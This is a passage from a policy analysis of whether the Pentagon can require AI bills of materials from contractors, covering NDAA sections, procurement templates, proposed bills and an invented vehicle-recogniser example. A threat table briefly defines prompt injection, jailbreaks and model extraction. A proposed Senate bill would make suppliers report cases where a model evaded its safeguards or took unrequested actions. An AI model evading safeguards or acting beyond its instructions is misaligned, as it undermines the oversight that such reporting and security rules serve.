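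Dana Simberkoff, an executive at the data-management company AvePoint, argued in a column for SC Media (2026) that the incident shows why organisations need AI BOMs. She wrote that responders would use them to find affected systems when a model or service becomes unsafe. Her company has a commercial interest in data governance, and the column gives no example of an organisation that used an AI BOM this way in July. Her claim is about tracing, where the argument for records is strongest. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through monitoring, when its software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several unusual signals.

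Some customers had a different worry, that private data had been exposed, which an AI BOM would not normally address. OpenAI's report describes agents reading rows from private datasets and copying private files. If the recogniser's developer had stored its 40,000 drone images in a private dataset on Hugging Face, the office would have wanted to know whether anyone had seen them. AI BOMs generally cover where a component came from, not every place where a supplier keeps a copy. On 16 July, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which only the developer could have done.

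## What the Pentagon can require, and from whom

No Pentagon-wide rule required the developer of the vehicle recogniser to tell the program office when or where it had downloaded its base model. A program office can require this for a single purchase without a new law by making an AI BOM a contract deliverable, as Army offices now do with SBOMs. A company that dislikes the condition can decline to bid. A law or department-wide rule would spare each office that negotiation and give every bidder the same terms. Members of Congress proposed such a rule in 2025, but the final law left it out.

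### Sections 1512 and 1513

Each year Congress sets defense policy in a National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It has two main sections on the security of the Pentagon's AI, and neither mentions a bill of materials.

Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own conduct. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The policy has to address seven threats, and a record of what went into a model would help with only some of them.

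| Threat in section 1512 | What it means | Would an accurate AI BOM help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model serialization attacks | Code hidden in a model file runs when a computer loads the file | A little, if it gives the file format |
| Model tampering | Someone alters the model | Yes, if the office compares hashes |
| Data leakage | Sensitive data escapes through the system | A little, if it shows what the developer trained on |
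| Prompt injection | An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads | No |
| Model extraction | An attacker rebuilds the model by querying it many times | No |
| Jailbreaks | A user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions | No |
| Supply chain attacks | An attacker corrupts something that the developer brings in | Yes, mainly for tracing |

The policy must also adopt "industry-recognized frameworks". Officials could choose the G7 elements or a framework that includes no inventory.

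Section 1513 is the one that affects contractors. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must develop a security framework that covers poisoned data and counterfeit parts in the supply chain, tampering, theft and insider risks. It applies to every AI system the department acquires and to its components, including source code, weights, development data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software that evaluates whether the system is trustworthy.

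That list looks much like the contents of an AI BOM, but Congress wrote it to set out what contractors must protect, and it does not require them to disclose any of it. The developer of the vehicle recogniser might have to keep its 40,000 drone images on a heavily guarded server without having to tell the office that Firm B had labelled 15,000 of them. The Pentagon could still use the section to ask for records. A contractor can hardly manage the risk of poisoned data without knowing where its data came from, so officials could reasonably include an AI BOM among the framework's best practices.

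To bind contractors, the Pentagon must amend the DFARS or take "other similar action". Congress also wants the framework to extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses the security of contractors that handle certain sensitive data. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. CMMC began with a provision in the act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in the autumn of 2025, nearly six years later. At that pace, contractors would not face the AI rules until about the end of 2031.

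The rules will apply to companies that have a contract "or other agreement" with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. In the invented example, that means the prime contractor. The model developer and the two labelling firms have no agreement with the department, so the rules would apply to them only if the Pentagon made the prime contractor pass the terms on to them. Even then, the rules would not apply to the publisher of the open-weight base model.

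Congress requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefit of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development and deployment. Where practicable, the Secretary must also tailor them narrowly to the technology that each company handles. The framework must put the most capable systems first, because hackers are most likely to want them, so a system that recognises vehicles might be a low priority.

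AI BOM entries such as a hash of the weights file and the name of the base model would probably pass the cost test, because a computer can hash the file in seconds or minutes and the developer already knows which base model it downloaded. A requirement to list every source of the photographs used to train the base model would probably fail, because nobody in the chain of contracts could comply and the Pentagon would lose most of its bidders.

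### The clause that Congress dropped

The House's early proposal was broader than what became section 1512. Section 1531 of a June 2025 subcommittee draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838—Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery*, had two main parts. The first is nearly identical to section 1512. The second would have extended every Pentagon policy on SBOMs to an "artificial intelligence software bill of materials", to the extent practicable. The Pentagon would have had 180 days to revise its rules.

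Friedman's *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill* (2025) reported in July that the full House committee was about to consider the bill of materials requirement. Friedman's *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (2025) reported the same day that the Senate committee had instead chosen a security framework for buying AI. The final act includes most of the House's policy text and a framework like the Senate's, but no bill of materials.

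The dropped clause was weaker than its name suggests. The draft defined the AI bill of materials as "records kept in the normal course of business" that identify each component, library and dependency of an AI application. Like an ordinary SBOM, these records would have identified the twelve libraries and perhaps the weights file, but not the images or the labelling firms. A developer that kept poor records could also have argued that it had nothing more to hand over.

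The accompanying report might have been more useful, because the Pentagon would have had to tell Congress within a year what the new requirements would cost. The public debate about AI BOMs still lacks such an estimate.

Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the act without a formal conference committee and released the text on 8 December with an explanatory statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Lawyers, including Greenberg Traurig in its *FY 2026 NDAA*, treat the statement as legislative history, which helps them interpret the act. Negotiators often use such statements to ask for things they left out of the law. A request to extend SBOM policy to AI where feasible, for example, would carry some political weight, because the same committees write the next year's bill. But contractors would have no duty to comply until the Pentagon put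 it into their contracts.

Two other sections of the act could lead to more disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1532 bans AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, names DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, and lets the Secretary grant waivers. To comply, contractors need to know which base model their AI is built on. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for testing and security. The team could use the framework to ask for a model's lineage, though Congress did not tell it to.

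### The deadlines and the push for speed

The policy under section 1512 and the status update under section 1513 were due on 16 June 2026. The Pentagon also had to give the armed services committees a review of its AI security by 31 August, including the risks from foreign models and from unauthorised use of AI by its staff. None of the three seems to be public. The Pentagon may still have met the deadlines, because the update and the review go to congressional committees and the act does not require anyone to publish them. The policy's absence is more surprising, since it is supposed to govern the whole department, but the Pentagon may have restricted its circulation.

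Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* summarises. One calls for rapid experimentation with leading commercial models and the removal of "bureaucratic barriers". According to Courtney, the same memorandum makes delivery of new models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for buying them.

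A vendor could meet both demands if the record were short, because it could hash a new model and name its predecessor on the day of release. But it could do little about a supplier that takes six weeks to answer a question about its data. A buyer who has to field the model within 30 days would then have to accept an incomplete record or miss the target, and the memorandum gives the buyer a strong reason to accept the incomplete record. The memorandum will probably also influence the cost test in section 1513, since the officials who weigh security against delay answer to the Secretary who asked for speed.

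### The software instruction of September 2026

The closest thing to a department-wide AI BOM requirement now in force is one paragraph of an instruction about software. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the instruction on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". The record goes into the software's evidence package, in a role "analogous to the SBOM".

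The paragraph is mainly about AI as a tool for writing code. If the prime contractor's programmers used a coding assistant to write the video viewer, the record would name the assistant and its version. The vehicle recogniser is part of the product, and the developer did not use it to write or test anything, so a contractor could leave it out. An office might argue for a broader reading, because the instruction gives the record's purpose as the traceability of "AI-driven components", but it would be safer to write that reading into the contract.

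The instruction also makes developers fully accountable for any code that AI writes for them and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for security or safety. The Pentagon thus requires a fairly modest record but is clear about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### The October templates and the Senate bill

On 20 October the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent buyers a set of templates for purchases of large language models. The templates are meant to enforce President Trump's executive order against "woke" AI, which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Vanguard USA, a news site citing DefenseScoop's 23 October report, lists three attachments: a form for offices to choose their transparency requirements, and separate language for solicitations and contracts.

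According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, vendors may have to supply an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, material for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles for unbiased AI. For riskier uses, buyers may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. The department can send a contractor written notice of an apparent violation, which the contractor has 15 business days to answer. The requirements also apply to subcontractors that help supply the model.

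These terms have more force than anything the Army proposed in 2023 because the Pentagon intends them to be material terms of the contract. In the memorandum behind them, the White House also asks agencies to make them material to payment, which increases the risk of a fraud case for a vendor that answers falsely. The templates show that the Pentagon can write questions about training into contracts when its leaders want the answers. Buyers may adapt the language to the complexity and risk of a purchase, so an office could perhaps add a question about the base model.

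The templates still leave large gaps. According to one attachment, the information available will depend on the contractor's role in the supply chain and its relationship with the model's developer, so a reseller may have little to offer. The templates may also not cover a vehicle recogniser, which is not a language model. The White House memorandum exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Reports of the Pentagon's guidance do not make clear how the department will treat these systems, which include its classified networks. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a concern that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly, which could deter smaller contractors.

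Earlier that month Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed regular reporting by the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report:

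- their security practices, and who has access to their weights and training
- theft, sabotage or unauthorised access involving their models or data
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took worrying actions that nobody had asked for

They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and a vulnerability within seven days of determining that it was material.

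If someone had tampered with a frontier model, such reports could help an office far more than a model card could, since they would show who had the opportunity. But the reported list doesn't include the models it was derived from or its data sources. The threshold would also exclude most of the small firms that build specialised models such as the vehicle recogniser.

### The next authorization act

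The act for fiscal year 2027 could also require an AI BOM. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), which the Oregon congresswoman offered in June, is the most demanding proposal so far. It would have barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending any contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" and could produce an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

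The amendment covers software, data and hardware. Each model would need its name, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence and an integrity reference, usually a hash. Each dataset would need twelve facts, including its supplier, creator, country of origin and processing history. The Pentagon would have to issue guidance on storing the records securely, with strict access controls and digital signatures. This would partly address the concern that a collection of these records would attract attackers. As in the other schemes, contractors would not be expressly required to say who labelled the data, though a careful one might list the labelling firms under processing history.

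Bynum's text has no exemption for trade secrets, small contracts or commercial products, and no option to mark a fact as unknown. Read literally, it would stop the contractor in the example from winning the contract, because nobody in its supply chain knows where the base model's photographs came from. It would also exclude anyone who built on a commercial model with secret training data, and many of the leading models fall into that group. The Pentagon would have to waive the rule, accept meaningless entries or give up those models. Adding an "unknown" option, as CISA did for SBOMs, would remove most of this problem.

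It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* mentions a program for reporting AI incidents but no bill of materials, although a short news summary could easily leave out one of many amendments.

The incident program would collect reports of AI failures and weaknesses from across the department, for systems in development and in the field. The law firm Wiley notes in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected disclosures. Wiley doubts that the protection is strong, because the draft provides only that a good-faith report will not "alone" lead to adverse action on a contract.

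Offices that learned of a fault through this program would still need records to trace it to their own systems.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also describes a framework for rapidly approving and deploying AI models on the department's shared platforms, where officials could ask for a record when a model is added. But Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that section 803 of the House bill would limit the contract clauses that apply to commercial products. Depending on its final wording, that could make it harder to impose AI security rules on companies that sell the Pentagon the same model they sell to everyone else. The Senate committee's bill would standardise how the services manage cyber risk, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition,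 Cyber Reforms*. This might ease the problem Courtney described of one service repeating another's checks.

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. The two chambers must agree on one version before the president can sign it.

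The program office in the example would learn very little about its vehicle recogniser from most of these measures:

| Measure | Status | What the office would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Law, with no deadline for the contract rules | Whether the prime contractor protects the model and its data |
| Software instruction | In force since 8 September 2026 | Which AI tools helped to write or test the video viewer |
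| October templates | In use for language models | Nothing, unless the office adapted them |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Proposed | Nothing, unless the contract were worth $100 million |
| House incident program | In the bill that the House passed | Faults that other people had reported |
| Bynum's amendment | Offered in June 2026, outcome unclear | The base model, its lineage and the datasets |

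### Weapons programs and frontier models

Whether the Pentagon could get the information in the bottom row depends on the supplier. In a weapons program, the Pentagon usually pays for much of the development and may be the only customer. A supplier that dislikes the terms cannot sell a targeting system to civilian buyers instead. The buying office can therefore require an AI BOM in the solicitation, score bidders on it, and refuse to accept the model until it receives the AI BOM.

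A Pentagon office loses most of its bargaining power when it signs the contract. Federal News Network's commentary *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) describes how the government was traditionally locked in once it had chosen a vendor. An office that asks two years later for the names of the firms that labelled the data will have to pay for them, if the contractor still has them. It should therefore ask before the award, or at a renewal, when the contractor could again lose the business.

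The Pentagon has less leverage over developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, because it is one customer among many. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. For a company that earns, say, $20 billion a year elsewhere, that is at most 1 percent of a year's revenue. If the Pentagon demanded a list of training data that the company refuses to give anyone else, the company would have to weigh that revenue against the risk of exposing a secret on which the rest of its business may depend. The Pentagon would have to offer more than money, such as strict limits on who sees the list.

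The Pentagon can put its questions directly to some model developers, an advantage that ordinary contractors lack. When BSA complains about passing the government's terms "up" to model developers, it assumes that the developer has no contract with the government. But in May 2026 the department made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks, and several of these companies develop models themselves.

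With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can also threaten to switch, but the threat works only if at least one supplier offers a better record than the rest. If they all keep their training data secret, switching won't get the Pentagon that information. Federal News Network argues for open-weight models, which the government can inspect and test, but their publishers may disclose no more about the training data than closed companies do.

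The Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fell out in early 2026 over the company's restrictions on military use, particularly for some surveillance and warfare. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements and designated it a supply chain risk, and in October the company was asking a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the designation. The dispute shows that the Pentagon and a leading supplier are both willing to lose the relationship over contract terms. But it was about how the military could use the models, so it is weak evidence of what either side would do over a demand for records. A company might accept a confidential disclosure more readily than a change in its rules of use.

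### Allied defense ministries

No public rule from the British, German or Indian defense ministry appears to require an AI BOM. Britain and Germany belong to the G7, but the group's AI elements are voluntary. The EU's AI Act has a military exemption, so German defense buyers cannot rely on it either. Australia's cyber agency only advises organisations to require an AI BOM from their suppliers.

An ally that wanted to make the record compulsory would face the same difficulty with frontier developers, probably with a smaller contract to offer. Its chances would be better if several ministries asked for the same fields, since a vendor could then fill in one file for all of them.
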